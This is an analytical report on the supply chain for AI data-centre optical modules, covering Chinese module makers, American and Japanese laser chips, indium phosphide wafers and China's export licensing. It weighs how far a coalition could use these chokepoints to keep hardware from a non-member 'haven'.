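Innolight also moved early to silicon photonics, which accounted for about 70% of its high-speed revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Nearly all 1.6T modules now use that design, according to Lightwave. The design needs fewer lasers, which helps when lasers are scarce.

New suppliers must also pass a large buyer's tests before it orders their modules in volume. Crealights' American sales fell in 2025, partly because some American customers were still testing its faster modules. Innolight has already passed these tests at the most important buyers. The Wire China (2026) names Google, Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba as customers, and Zhitongcaijing's *Zhongji Xuchuang (03308) will sell 54.5 million shares globally* (2026) reports that Innolight's five largest customers provided 76% of its revenue in 2025 and 82% in the first quarter of 2026.

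Qualification by large buyers protects Innolight from competitors but would do little to keep a haven from getting modules. A cloud company can wait for the most reliable module, but a haven with no other source could accept modules that no large buyer has approved and put up with more failures.

American spending on AI is behind much of the growth. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together spent $164.9 billion on capital investment, 86% more than a year earlier. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 64.7 billion yuan (under $10 billion). Young takes these totals from Innolight's half-year report, which also shows that customers outside China provided 95% of its revenue. The United States accounted for 57% of revenue in 2025, down from 76% in 2023.

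Chinese module makers therefore depend on American customers about as much as those customers depend on them. Innolight would lose nearly all its revenue if Beijing ordered a general halt to exports, but refusing to supply a single small haven would cost almost nothing.

### The makers that sell mainly at home

Below the two leaders, China has many module makers, most of them small. Cignal AI's component study covers about a dozen Chinese companies, including Accelink, HG Genuine and Hisense Broadband but not Crealights. A Chinese maker ranked fifth among the world's specialist module firms in 2024 but had only 3.5% of data-centre module revenue.

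Counterpoint says that export controls on advanced accelerators have kept Chinese cloud operators to less dense clusters, which need only 100G and 400G modules. Makers that depend on those operators earn much less than Innolight. Crealights, which passed its Hong Kong listing hearing in June according to Caixin's *Crealights Takes Step Closer to Hong Kong IPO as Data Center Boom* (2026), made about 90% of its 2025 sales in China and lost 100 million yuan. Its overseas revenue halved that year, partly because some projects in Malaysia had ended. Innolight sold 2.16 billion yuan of products in China in the first half of 2026, which was only 5% of its revenue but more than Crealights's total sales in 2025.

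Source Photonics shows that a firm outside the top two can prosper if it wins foreign orders. It accounted for 16% of revenue and 53% of profit at DSBJ in the first quarter of 2026, according to LEDinside.

Smaller makers lag in scale more than in technology. The fifth-ranked firm already mass-produces 800G modules and had sent 1.6T samples to customers by early 2026. This matters to a coalition because Beijing could watch two large exporters fairly easily, but it would also have to watch a dozen or more smaller firms with thin margins and good reason to welcome a foreign buyer who pays well. A trading company in a third country could place the order, so the buyer would not need to be a declared haven.

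### How fast others could replace Chinese output

Counterpoint estimates that Western makers lack the cleanrooms, automated packaging lines and yields to absorb Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. Two years is therefore closer to a minimum for replacing that output.

AOI could make 90,000 800G modules a month at the end of 2025, according to *Applied Optoelectronics Plans 500,000-Unit Monthly 800G Capacity by End of 2026* (2026). In November 2026 it reported a total capacity of nearly 330,000 modules a month, which may include slower ones. It expects to have equipment to make more than 500,000 modules a month at 800G and 1.6T by the end of December, and more than a million by the end of 2027.

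Even if AOI meets those targets, it would cover less than a quarter of the gap. At the rate of early 2026, makers ship about 80 million fast modules a year. Two-thirds of that is around 53 million, while a million a month from AOI would be only 12 million. AOI also says that its American expansion for 2027 will take longer than planned because of delays in getting electricity and other construction problems. Its existing customers would want most of the extra output, since management expects demand to exceed capacity until the middle of 2027 (Stock Alarm, 2026).

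Coherent is much larger, but it would have to more than quadruple its sales to take over the Chinese share. Tom's Hardware reported that it was already overbooked, even with a $2 billion investment from Nvidia on the way to the American makers. TrendForce reports that Coherent and Lumentum are expanding, as are Taiwanese firms such as Elite Advanced Laser and LuxNet. It also warns that lasers are in short supply, so new assembly lines may have to wait for parts.

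Innolight, the leader, is expanding faster. Its share sale raised about $6.8 billion, according to Young. It plans to spend 30% of the proceeds on new capacity, which it expects to add up to 50 million modules a year within three years. At the upper end, its annual capacity would grow by an average of nearly 17 million modules each year, more than AOI's entire target for the end of 2027. Eoptolink has filed for its own Hong Kong listing, which could raise up to $5 billion (The Next Web, *Eoptolink files for Hong Kong listing that could raise up to $5bn*, 2026).

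Innolight's budget also suggests that money is not the main obstacle for its rivals. Thirty per cent of the proceeds is about $2 billion, a small sum beside the quarterly capital spending of any large American cloud company. A newcomer would pay more for the same output, because Innolight is extending plants that already have trained staff and approved products, but American cloud companies could easily afford that too. They would still need time to gain experience with high-yield assembly, and would have to wait for lasers, electricity and test results.

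Changing a plant's owner might be quicker than building a new plant. Counterpoint expects that American restrictions based on ownership could push Chinese makers into restructuring or joint ventures. If a non-Chinese owner took over a Thai plant, the machines and most of the workers would stay. It is uncertain whether the plant could maintain its yields without engineers and parts from China, and Beijing might well block the sale.

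Supply could also loosen without any new competitor. Young warns that Innolight could have a lot of idle capacity if AI spending slows. At present a haven would have to compete with Google and Microsoft for scarce modules, but in a glut many makers would be eager to sell to it.

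## Laser chips and the American and Japanese hold on them

A module maker can expand only as fast as it can get lasers. In 2025, American and Japanese companies had about 95% of the open market for the fast EMLs that AI modules use. The other main type, CW lasers, leaves modulation to a separate silicon chip. The American and Japanese share of these was about two-thirds to three-quarters, because a Chinese company, Yuanjie, had become one of the biggest sellers. Module makers can use either type for most links inside a cluster, so the weaker hold on CW lasers limits the leverage that the near-monopoly in EMLs provides.

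### Making an EML

An EML starts as an indium phosphide wafer in a reactor. In a process called epitaxial growth, gases carrying indium, phosphorus and other elements flow over the hot wafer, and their atoms settle on it in layers that continue its crystal pattern. Some of the layers, known as quantum wells, are only a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) thick. They hold electrons and holes close together, which makes them more likely to combine and emit light. The thickness and composition of the wells set the light's wavelength, so a small drift in reactor conditions can ruin the chips from one part of a wafer.

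A plain laser chip tends to emit several wavelengths at once. These travel through fibre at slightly different speeds, so the pulses smear over distance. To prevent this, the maker draws a grating, a row of fine ridges, with an electron beam, then etches it into the chip and grows more crystal over it. Each ridge reflects a little light, and the reflections reinforce one another only at a wavelength λ = 2 × n × d, where d is the spacing of the ridges and n is the factor by which the crystal slows light. For the 1,310-nanometre light common in data centres, with n at about 3.2, the spacing is about 205 nanometres. An error of one nanometre in the spacing would shift the wavelength by more than six nanometres.

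The modulator sits on the same chip, in front of the laser. When the modulator has no voltage on it, the laser's light passes through, because each photon has slightly too little energy to lift an electron across the crystal's energy gap. A voltage lowers the energy needed, so the modulator absorbs the light. The modulator's quantum wells therefore need a slightly larger gap than the laser's, and the same layers cannot easily serve for both. Manufacturers commonly grow the laser's layers over the whole wafer, etch them away where the modulators will go, and grow different layers in the spaces, so the two crystals meet end to end. Defects at this joint scatter light and shorten the chip's life. Some of the materials also oxidise if exposed to air before the second growth.

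The maker then etches a narrow light guide, adds metal contacts, thins the wafer and splits it into bars. It puts a reflective coating on the back face of each bar and a transparent one on the front, so that most of the light leaves through the front. After cutting the bars into chips, the maker measures each chip's light output and response to very fast signals, and carries out ageing tests, running chips at high temperature and current to find those that would fail early.

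### Why 200-gigabit EMLs are scarce

Doubling the speed of a lane makes the modulator much harder to design. A modulator stores electric charge like a capacitor, and the driver must charge and discharge it for every symbol. In a simple model, its bandwidth, the highest frequency it can follow, is 1/(2πRC), where R is the resistance of the circuit and C is the modulator's capacitance. A lane carrying 106 billion symbols a second needs a bandwidth of at least half that, or 53 gigahertz. With a typical R of 50 ohms, C can then be no more than about 60 quadrillionths of a farad, half the limit for a 100-gigabit lane.

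Shortening the modulator is the easiest way to reduce its capacitance, but a shorter modulator absorbs less light, which pushes the four brightness levels closer together and makes errors more likely. Designers can compensate with a higher voltage or with wells that absorb more strongly, but the driver chip limits the voltage, and those wells also absorb some light when the modulator should be transparent. A design that meets every requirement tolerates little manufacturing variation, so more chips fail their tests.

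Few contract factories offer the whole process, so most laser makers run their own factories. A newcomer has to master crystal growth, gratings, the joint between laser and modulator, and high-frequency testing, then wait while module makers run long reliability tests. Wafer size also limits output. TrendForce reports that Coherent is speeding up its move to six-inch indium phosphide wafers, which have four times the area of three-inch ones.

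A CW laser avoids many of these difficulties. It has no modulator, so its maker needs no second set of wells, no joint between laser and modulator, and no high-frequency test. The laser only has to stay bright and steady, though making it still takes hundreds of process steps. The silicon chip loses some of the light, so current 1.6T modules use lasers of 70 or 100 milliwatts, and the heat and current at that power quickly wear out weak laser chips.

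CW lasers are therefore easier to make, but still hard to make in huge numbers. TrendForce says long waits for equipment are one limit on expansion. Cutting wafers into chips and running ageing tests also limit it, because both take a lot of labour. Many makers send that work to outside firms, which have become bottlenecks too.

### Who makes them, and where

In TrendForce's June 2026 estimates, Lumentum, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric together hold about 72% of the EML market, and five suppliers hold about 74% of CW laser capacity. Broadcom and Sumitomo Electric have the most CW capacity, followed by Coherent and then by LandMark and LuxNet of Taiwan, which TrendForce counts together.

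The table breaks down 2025 revenue from lasers that makers sold to other companies for modules of 400G and above. The EML shares are approximate because they come from subtracting CW sales from the total.

| Maker | Home country | Share of 100G and 200G EMLs | Share of CW lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumentum | United States | 38% | 11% |
| Broadcom | United States | 22% | 18% |
| Sumitomo Electric | Japan | 21% | 32% |
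| Mitsubishi Electric | Japan | 9% | 5% |
| Coherent | United States | 5 to 6% | Under 5% |
| Yuanjie | China | Close to zero | 24% |
| All others | Various | 4 to 5% | 6 to 11% |

Lumentum, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric together account for 69% of fast EML revenue, close to TrendForce's 72%. But Sumitomo Electric's fast EML revenue was more than twice that of Mitsubishi Electric, which TrendForce ranks among the top three. TrendForce probably counts slower EMLs too, since only about a quarter of Mitsubishi Electric's laser revenue came from chips for the fastest modules.

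TrendForce does not list Yuanjie among the leaders in CW laser capacity. But capacity can differ widely from outside sales, because Coherent and Broadcom use some of their lasers in their own products. Yuanjie is a much more important supplier to module makers buying CW lasers on the open market than the capacity ranking suggests.

Both markets are highly concentrated by the American standard, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,500 for fast EMLs and at least 2,000 for CW lasers. For a coalition, the share of supply outside its control is more useful than the index. If the coalition included the United States and Japan but not China, at most about 5% of fast EMLs on the open market and at least 24% of CW lasers would come from elsewhere. The coalition would therefore meet Fishman's test of a share near 90% for fast EMLs but not for CW lasers. Adding China would give it control of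 almost all of both.

Lumentum is a Californian company, but its main EML factory, which it acquired with the American firm Oclaro in 2018, is in Sagamihara, near Tokyo. Japan's export authorities therefore have a direct say over the largest source of fast EMLs. Asianet Newsable's *LITE Stock Gains Then Fades After-Hours As $7.2B Loss Overshadows Beat* reports that Lumentum has also acquired an indium phosphide factory in Greensboro, North Carolina, to make more lasers for AI.

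Mitsubishi Electric makes its lasers at Itami, near Osaka, and Sumitomo Electric's lasers are also Japanese. Coherent makes indium phosphide chips in Texas and Sweden, and Broadcom makes them in Pennsylvania. Yuanjie's two working plants are both in Shaanxi province in central China. It has also started building a plant in the United States, which would be subject to American law.

The United States and Japan could coordinate a ban on EML exports more easily than a larger coalition could coordinate a ban on module exports, because fewer governments would have to agree.

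### How buyers have tied up the supply

According to TrendForce, Nvidia reserved a large part of the world's EML capacity in advance, partly because its own work on silicon photonics and co-packaged optics was going more slowly than planned. Waiting times for EMLs then stretched beyond 2027, and Google and Meta have since reserved laser capacity too.

In March 2026 Nvidia went further and announced investments of $2 billion each in two of its suppliers, Lumentum and Coherent, on the same day. The Lumentum investment is to pay for research, capacity and a new American factory. Nvidia also made a purchase commitment worth several billion dollars and gained rights to Lumentum's future capacity for advanced laser components (NVIDIA, 2026). The Coherent deal includes a similar purchase commitment, and Nvidia's rights under it also cover optical networking products (NVIDIA, 2026).

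The agreements secure supply for Nvidia, but neither is exclusive, so Lumentum and Coherent can still sell to others. However, customers without a reservation have to wait behind those that have one.

Lumentum's results show how strong its position has become. RTTNews' *Lumentum Q1 Earnings Surges, Shares Fall On Acquisition News* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $1.26 billion, up 136% from a year earlier, and an operating margin of 28.5%, up from 1.3%. Part of the margin gain comes from spreading fixed costs over more chips, and some of the rest probably comes from higher prices in a shortage. Lumentum expects revenue of about $1.6 billion for the next quarter.

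Marvell, which supplies many of the signal chips in modules, agreed in November to buy Lumentum for $115 billion. Lumentum's shares traded at roughly $790 after the news, far below the offer of $1,132 a share, so investors were evidently unsure they would receive that price. If the deal closes, one American company will sell both the DSPs and the most important EMLs that Chinese module makers buy. Washington would then have one fewer company to deal with, but it already has legal authority over both.

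The shortage may not last. TrendForce expects the combined capacity for EMLs and CW lasers to double in 2026, to about 50.7 million chips a month, or some 600 million a year. It also forecast that nearly 63 million modules of 800G and above would ship that year. Even if each used eight EMLs, they would need about 500 million lasers, and silicon photonics modules need far fewer each.

Some of that capacity will arrive late in the year, some will go to slower modules or other products, and some chips will fail their tests. Innolight and Eoptolink are also growing faster than many forecasts assumed. Still, the gap between laser supply and demand could narrow considerably in 2027. If it does, a coalition that relied on the shortage to keep lasers away from a haven would lose that advantage, but it would still control the small number of EML makers.

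### How far Chinese laser makers have come

Yuanjie, founded in Shaanxi in 2013, is the best test of whether China can replace American and Japanese lasers. It is seeking a Hong Kong listing and so has reason to look large, but its sales of laser chips for data centres rose from 225,000 in 2023 to 2.3 million in 2024 and 17.7 million in 2025. In 2025 it ranked sixth in the world by revenue from outside customers in laser chips of all kinds, and second, behind Sumitomo Electric, in lasers for fast silicon photonics modules.

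Almost all of this growth came from CW lasers. Yuanjie's revenue from lasers for modules of 400G and above was about 380 million yuan (roughly $53 million), and its revenue from CW lasers was within 10 million yuan of that. It therefore sold less than 10 million yuan of 100G and 200G EMLs. Its data-centre chips sold for an average of 22 yuan (about $3). Even at that price, which is probably too low for a fast EML, 10 million yuan would buy only about 450,000 chips, enough for 56,000 eight-lane modules. The industry shipped more than 42 million fast modules that year.

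Yuanjie offers a 100G EML for 400G and 800G modules and a 200G EML for 1.6T modules, and it plans to sell them on a larger scale in the near term. Its plant had little room for this in 2025, when it ran at 90% of capacity. In August 2026, the company announced that it would spend 4.3 billion yuan on expansion, about seven times its 2025 revenue, according to Tang in *China's Yuanjie Jumps on USD637.5 Million Plan to Boost Laser Chip Capacity*.

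Other Chinese companies have not filled the gap either. Makers outside the six named in the table, Chinese or not, together sold at most about 350 million yuan (under $50 million) of fast EMLs to outside customers in 2025, out of a total of about 7.1 billion yuan. Yuanjie is the only Chinese firm among the six, so the combined sales of all other Chinese firms cannot exceed that amount. One of the larger suppliers in Hubei province specialises in 10 to 50 gigabit chips, which are too slow for current AI modules.

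These figures leave out lasers that companies make for their own modules, so they understate what China can produce. Source Photonics makes optical chips as well as modules. The Chinese module maker that ranked fifth in the world in 2024 mass-produces its own 75-milliwatt CW lasers, but was still developing its 100G and 200G EMLs in early 2026. It could make about 12 million optical chips of all kinds in 2025 and plans a new plant in Xiamen for advanced lasers. A haven starting from nothing has little chance of making EMLs in time, since they have taken this long even for a firm with its own laser factory and more than 20 years in the industry.

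American and Japanese makers are also improving their lasers. Lumentum demonstrated an EML for 400-gigabit lanes in 2026, according to TrendForce, while Yuanjie had only begun research on lasers faster than 200 gigabits. But a haven does not need the newest lasers, because a cluster with 100-gigabit lanes can still train large models, though it needs more fibres and modules for the same bandwidth. Chinese makers will probably enter the market with 100G EMLs first.

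### What Innolight and Eoptolink buy

Yuanjie's largest customer is almost certainly Innolight. That customer, a module maker headquartered in Shandong province and listed in Shenzhen, bought 321 million yuan of Yuanjie's chips in 2025, eight times as much as in 2024 and 53% of Yuanjie's revenue. Innolight fits that description, and Wei says it is based in Longkou, a city in Shandong. Innolight was also among the first to use CW lasers in large numbers, and it turned to Yuanjie when those lasers were in short supply worldwide.

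Innolight cannot have bought many fast EMLs from Yuanjie, which sold few to anyone. Its purchases from other Chinese suppliers are harder to trace, but the limit on open-market sales means they must also have been small relative to its needs. Innolight therefore still depended on American and Japanese suppliers for EMLs in 2025.

Eoptolink seems to rely on Yuanjie much less. No company from Sichuan province, where Eoptolink is based, was among Yuanjie's five largest customers in 2025. The fifth-largest spent 21 million yuan (about $3 million), so Eoptolink must have spent less, unless it bought through a distributor. It may buy CW lasers from other suppliers, Chinese or foreign.

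Innolight may also want to own some of its suppliers. Wei reports that the company planned to spend 15% of the money from its Hong Kong share sale on acquisitions and investments in its supply chain, and another 10% on making that chain more resilient. Together, that is about $1.7 billion, nearly as much as Nvidia put into Lumentum. Innolight has not earmarked the money for lasers, but they are the scarcest part of its modules and the one most exposed to foreign export controls.

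### How silicon photonics weakens the hold

Nvidia's reservations were a commercial decision, but they left other buyers short of EMLs, much as a coalition's embargo would. Those buyers kept building data centres. TrendForce reports that cloud companies and module makers looked for other suppliers and turned to silicon photonics with CW lasers, and that laser makers began sending crystal growth to specialist firms in Taiwan. Silicon photonics rose from 29% of data-centre optical revenue in 2024 to 38% in 2025. The shortage sped up this shift but was not its only cause, because the shift had already begun and also reduces power use and cost.

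EML sales are still growing. They roughly doubled to $1.9 billion in 2025 and are forecast to reach $3.1 billion in 2026, while sales of CW lasers were only about $200 million in 2025 and are forecast to reach $900 million in 2026. The difference in use is smaller than the difference in sales, because a CW laser is cheaper and serves several lanes.

Yuanjie sold 17.7 million data-centre lasers in 2025. A 1.6T module uses two to four CW lasers, so these could have supplied roughly 4 to 9 million modules, between a tenth and a fifth of the fast modules shipped that year. A module maker that switches to a CW-laser design moves from a laser market where American and Japanese firms have about 95% of sales to one where a single Chinese company has almost a quarter. It also needs a silicon photonics chip, but foundries in several countries can make one.

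Washington and Tokyo could still do serious damage to Innolight as a whole by cutting off its supply of lasers. Its lines can make 39.6 million modules a year, and if they all made silicon photonics modules, they would need about 80 to 160 million CW lasers. Yuanjie's entire 2025 output would cover between a ninth and a quarter of that. Once its stock of lasers ran out, Innolight would have to shut most of its lines until Yuanjie and its Chinese rivals expanded. American cloud companies would also suffer badly, because the United States accounts for more than half of Innolight's revenue.

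The same calculation gives a very different result for a haven. An order of 100,000 silicon photonics modules would contain at most 400,000 CW lasers, about 2% of what Yuanjie sold in 2025. If Beijing were outside the coalition and willing to help, or merely failed to watch its exporters closely, one Chinese laser maker and one Chinese module maker could fill the order without American or Japanese lasers.

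Higher laser prices would not stop the haven either. Four CW lasers cost about $12, less than 3% of the price of a typical fast module in 2025, so even a tenfold rise in their price would add only about $110 to the module.

A haven is more likely to buy finished modules than loose lasers, because assembling modules is difficult. To use lasers as leverage over a haven, the United States and Japan would have to make their sales to Innolight, Eoptolink and the smaller module makers conditional on what those firms do with the modules. Innolight would have good reason to comply, since it needs foreign lasers for most of its business. A smaller maker that sells mainly in China and uses Chinese CW lasers would have much less to lose by refusing.

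Chinese laser makers also have foreign suppliers. Yuanjie buys from Europe and Japan as well as China, and its process needs specialised reactors and electron-beam machines. Restrictions on that equipment might slow its expansion, but the machines it already has would keep working. Its five largest suppliers in 2025, which sold it wafers, gold, components and packaging services, were all Chinese.

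The American makers in turn depend on China for some of their wafers. *Lumentum-Aktie springt nach starkem Quartal und optimistischer Prognose deutlich an* (Schmal, Schneider and Zoller, 2026) reports that Lumentum has secured wafers until 2031 from AXT, whose factories are in China, under a contract that includes $87 million in deposits.

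## Indium phosphide and China's export licences

China produces about 70% of the world's indium, but this gives it less control over the material for AI lasers than reports often suggest. Laser makers buy indium phosphide wafers rather than the metal, and Japanese firms supply more than half of those wafers. American, Japanese and Taiwanese firms do most of the next step, epitaxy, which grows thin laser layers on the wafer. China's hold on wafers comes mainly from AXT, an American company whose factories are in China. AXT has needed a Chinese licence to export its wafers since February 2025, and the effects are the best real-world test of leverage in this supply chain.

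### Indium metal

Crangle (2026) estimates in *Indium*, a US Geological Survey summary, that Chinese refiners produced 760 of the world's 1,100 tonnes of indium in 2025. South Korea produced 180, Japan 65 and Canada 40. Most indium goes into the transparent, conductive coating in flat screens, and lasers use very little. A three-inch indium phosphide wafer 0.6 millimetres thick contains roughly 10 grams of indium, worth about $4 at 2025 prices.

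*China's Indium Phosphide Surge* (Global Semi Research, 2026) reports estimates of wafer demand ranging from 600,000 to 1.5 million, with several wafer sizes mixed together. If all 1.5 million were three-inch wafers, they would contain about 15 tonnes of indium. Even if wafer makers wasted three-quarters of every crystal and recovered none of the waste, they would need only 60 tonnes, less than a fifth of what refiners outside China already produce.

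Those refiners also have spare capacity. By Crangle's figures, they produced about 330 tonnes in 2025 but could produce about 585 a year. Japan and South Korea also recover indium from scrap coating material. The United States refines no indium, but only 12% of its indium imports from 2021 to 2024 came from China.

A Chinese ban on indium exports would hurt screen makers far more than laser makers, who could outbid them because indium is a small part of the cost of an indium phosphide wafer. But wafer makers need much purer indium than screen makers do, so they might run short of purification plants before they ran short of metal.

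### Wafers and epitaxy

A wafer maker first reacts purified indium with phosphorus to form a polycrystal, a solid made up of many small crystals. It melts the polycrystal and cools it slowly from a small seed, so that the ingot forms as one crystal. Phosphorus tends to boil out of the melt, so the furnace must keep the melt under about 27 times atmospheric pressure. Uneven cooling strains the crystal and leaves dislocations, which are faults in the rows of atoms that can ruin lasers built on the wafer. Wider crystals are harder to cool evenly, which is one reason six-inch wafers are scarce. The maker then saws the ingot into discs and polishes them. According to Global Semi Research, Chinese newcomers can buy suitable furnaces without much trouble but have difficulty controlling the growth.

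AXT and Sumitomo Electric together make almost 80% of the world's indium phosphide wafers, and JX Advanced Metals of Japan makes about 10%, according to Creamer Media's *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*. Global Semi Research puts Sumitomo at about 42%, AXT at 36% and JX at 13%. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 3,200, so wafer supply is more concentrated than supply of either type of laser. Beijing's export controls reach AXT, which has about a third of the market, and a few smaller Chinese makers. Their combined share is still far below the 90% in Fishman's definition of a chokepoint.

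Many laser makers do their own epitaxy, while others send wafers to specialists, including VPEC and LandMark in Taiwan. In either case, a delay in wafers soon delays epitaxy. The reactors also need gases that carry indium, usually trimethylindium, and China controls exports of those too.

### An American company under Chinese export law

China's Ministry of Commerce and customs administration issued *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第10号* (2025) on 4 February 2025. The notice, which took effect the same day, introduced export licences for indium phosphide, trimethylindium, triethylindium and the technology to make them. It does not list indium metal, finished lasers or optical modules.

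Accounts of the licence rule often miss that it doesn't cover indium metal. Crangle describes the restrictions as covering indium itself, and cites a 72% fall in China's exports of unwrought indium between September 2024 and September 2025. The rule cannot directly explain that fall. Comparing two single months may exaggerate it, and exporters may have grown cautious. In June 2026, Reuters' *China tightens indium metal's export scrutiny as AI demand increases* reported that Chinese customs had asked a European buyer to identify its end users, and that a North American buyer was waiting several days for approvals that used to take one day. Reuters found no blocked shipments.

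AXT has its headquarters in Fremont, California, but its subsidiary Beijing Tongmei makes the wafers at three sites in China. The US government can regulate the parent company, but the wafers have to clear Chinese customs. Innolight is in the opposite position, as a Chinese company whose Thai factories can export without going through Chinese customs.

AXT could not easily move. It owns parts of ten Chinese companies that supply its raw materials. One, JinMei, makes the polycrystal and has begun to refine high-purity indium. Another makes crucibles. AXT has also applied to list Beijing Tongmei in Shanghai, and its finance chief, Gary Fischer, told investors in February 2026 that Tongmei counts as a Chinese company there.

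### What happened to AXT's exports

AXT needed a permit for every customer order and received its first for indium phosphide only in late June 2025, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026). That was almost five months after the rule took effect. AXT reported that its indium phosphide revenue in the second quarter of 2025 came mainly from uses in China, so exports had nearly stopped.

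| Quarter | AXT's indium phosphide revenue | State of licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $9.1 million | No licence needed |
| Q2 2025 | $3.6 million | First permit in late June |
| Q3 2025 | $13.1 million | Permits take about three months |
| Q4 2025 | $8.0 million | Fewer permits than AXT expected |
| Q1 2026 | $13.6 million | More permits |
| Q2 2026 | $30.7 million | New batch from late May |
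| Q3 2026 | $54.3 million | Licences still required for exports |

For a few months the process looked predictable. Semiconductor Today reported that permits took about 60 business days in the third quarter of 2025, and customers began ordering earlier to allow for the wait. Then permits slowed again. Timothy Bettles, AXT's head of business development, told investors in February 2026 that the process was "not transparent at all" and that geopolitics probably played a part. The ministry had also refused a couple of applications for the first time, asking for them to be resubmitted with more information. AXT's chief executive, Morris Young, took this as a good sign, because officials who wanted to say no could have left the applications unanswered.

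Each permit gave AXT at most six months to ship the order. The company made wafers without waiting for approval, so finished and half-finished goods accumulated in its clean room. Young agreed with an analyst on the AXT call that the company could have shipped roughly $20 million a quarter if it had the permits. Its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 was $8 million, so at the low point the licence system held back about 60% of what AXT could have shipped.

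North America's share of AXT's revenue fell to 1% in that quarter, from 10% a year earlier, while Europe's rose from 12% to 17.5% in three months. Beijing may have treated American orders more strictly, but the figures do not prove it, because American laser makers can take delivery at their factories in Japan or Europe, and quarterly sales depend on which few permits arrive in the quarter.

The Taiwanese epitaxy firms VPEC and LandMark also had trouble getting wafers because AXT was waiting for permits. In early May 2026 the American laser maker Coherent, which gets most of its wafers from AXT, warned investors of a shortage. Creamer Media reports that the average price of a six-inch wafer had risen 250% since the controls began, to $5,000, which implies an earlier price of about $1,400.

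Licences explain only part of that rise. Young told investors in February that AXT already had more orders than it could manufacture, and that two customers had said that week their forecasts were growing weekly. Wafers would have become scarce in 2026 even under free trade, but the controls made the shortage start earlier and last longer for buyers outside China.

### The May 2026 summit and the rules since

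At least two large American makers of photonic chips asked industry bodies for help with licences. American and Chinese trade negotiators discussed indium phosphide in Seoul before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. Coherent's chief executive, Jim Anderson, travelled with Trump's business delegation, partly to raise the licence delays.

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), China "will address U.S. concerns" about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals, including indium. The fact sheet sets no date and does not commit China to changing its licence rule. S&P Global (2026) noted that Beijing's follow-up statements did not mention the rare-earth deal. The White House had made a much stronger claim after a summit in Busan in October 2025, when it said China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals (Aaj TV, *White House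 gets small rare earth win*).

China began to license a new batch of indium phosphide wafer exports in late May. *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han, 2026) cites people in the supply chain who said the relief was limited and unlikely to end the shortage soon. By the summer, AXT said that permits were coming more regularly in some regions but that their timing was still impossible to predict.

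The licence requirement itself remained in place. In October 2026 the commerce ministry issued new measures on drones, tunnel-boring machines, dredgers and some AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists no change for indium phosphide, but it does list revised procedures for customs officers to hold shipments they suspect of containing controlled goods.

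On 24 November the ministry extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* lists no indium product among the goods covered. China also kept its ban on exporting dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. That ban should cover indium phosphide, which is on the dual-use list. In November AXT still distinguished between exports and sales inside China, which need no licence.

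### Delay and price

AXT's indium phosphide revenue reached a record $54.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times the figure a year earlier, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*. The company's gross margin rose from 22.4% to 56.1% over the same period, helped by higher wafer prices and a shift to larger wafers. AXT expected total revenue to grow to about $90 million in the fourth quarter, with all of the growth coming from indium phosphide.

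Much of the recovery came from sales inside China, which grew far more than exports. The rise to $13.1 million in the third quarter of 2025 came mainly from customers abroad. In the second quarter of 2026, AXT reported that China accounted for more than half of its $30.7 million in sales. Exports had therefore grown a little in nine months, to at most about $15 million, even with higher prices.

Exports probably rose more after that. Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP* reports that Bettles expected customers outside China to account for between 40% and 60% of revenue. If that held for indium phosphide in the third quarter, AXT sold between $22 million and $33 million of it outside China, well above its indium phosphide sales to all customers in any quarter of 2025. By then AXT was rationing its output among all its customers, in every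 country, and factory capacity had become at least as tight a limit as the licences.

Laser production outside China slowed less than one might expect from the wafer figures. Creamer Media quotes an analyst who says Lumentum quadrupled production and has still sold all its output through 2028. Lumentum could keep producing because it bought its wafers mainly from Sumitomo and JX, and Sumitomo said China's controls had not affected its production.

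The higher price did little damage either. Global Semi Research estimates that a three-inch wafer yields just over 200 of the most powerful CW lasers, or several times as many of the 70-milliwatt lasers that a current module may use. If it yields 600 of the 70-milliwatt lasers, a six-inch wafer yields about 2,400. The rise in the wafer's price from $1,400 to $5,000 then adds $1.50 to each laser and $6 to a module with four of them, little more than 1% of the module's price. A laser maker with long-term contracts might struggle to pass on that cost, but it would not stop any data centre from being built.

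The licences stopped one supplier, AXT, from exporting for almost five months, then delayed its exports for about a year and pushed up prices. China could do this with a third of the wafers only because the other makers had little spare capacity. Wafers were a bottleneck, as defined earlier, and Beijing used its position in it. If Japanese makers had had spare capacity, the same controls would mostly have sent AXT's customers to Sumitomo.

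Beijing also had a reason to avoid a full ban, because a long halt in exports would eventually have left Chinese assembly lines short of parts. Innolight and Eoptolink, China's most successful module makers, depend on American and Japanese lasers, some of which are made on AXT wafers. Licensing each order let officials press foreign firms while watching the effect at home. They could also see who was buying how much, an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

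Beijing's gains from the pressure are hard to judge. The pressure brought indium phosphide into talks between the two governments, but those talks also covered tariffs, aircraft and farm goods, and no American concession can be traced to wafers alone.

### Closer ties to AXT, inside and outside China

The exemption for domestic sales gives Chinese laser makers an advantage that grows as export licences take longer. They can get wafers from Beijing Tongmei as soon as the factory has them, while a foreign rival may wait three months or more for the same order. AXT's revenue from Chinese laser makers more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, for the second quarter in a row.

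Casela, a laser maker in Nanjing, agreed to buy 173 million yuan (about $25.4 million) of wafers during 2027 in return for reserved capacity and priority, according to Semiconductor Today's *Nanjing-based Casela to buy $25.4m of InP wafers from AXT's Tongmei*. It must pay in full by the end of 2026. Chinese buyers are still short of wafers because AXT rations them too, but they don't need an export licence to receive their share.

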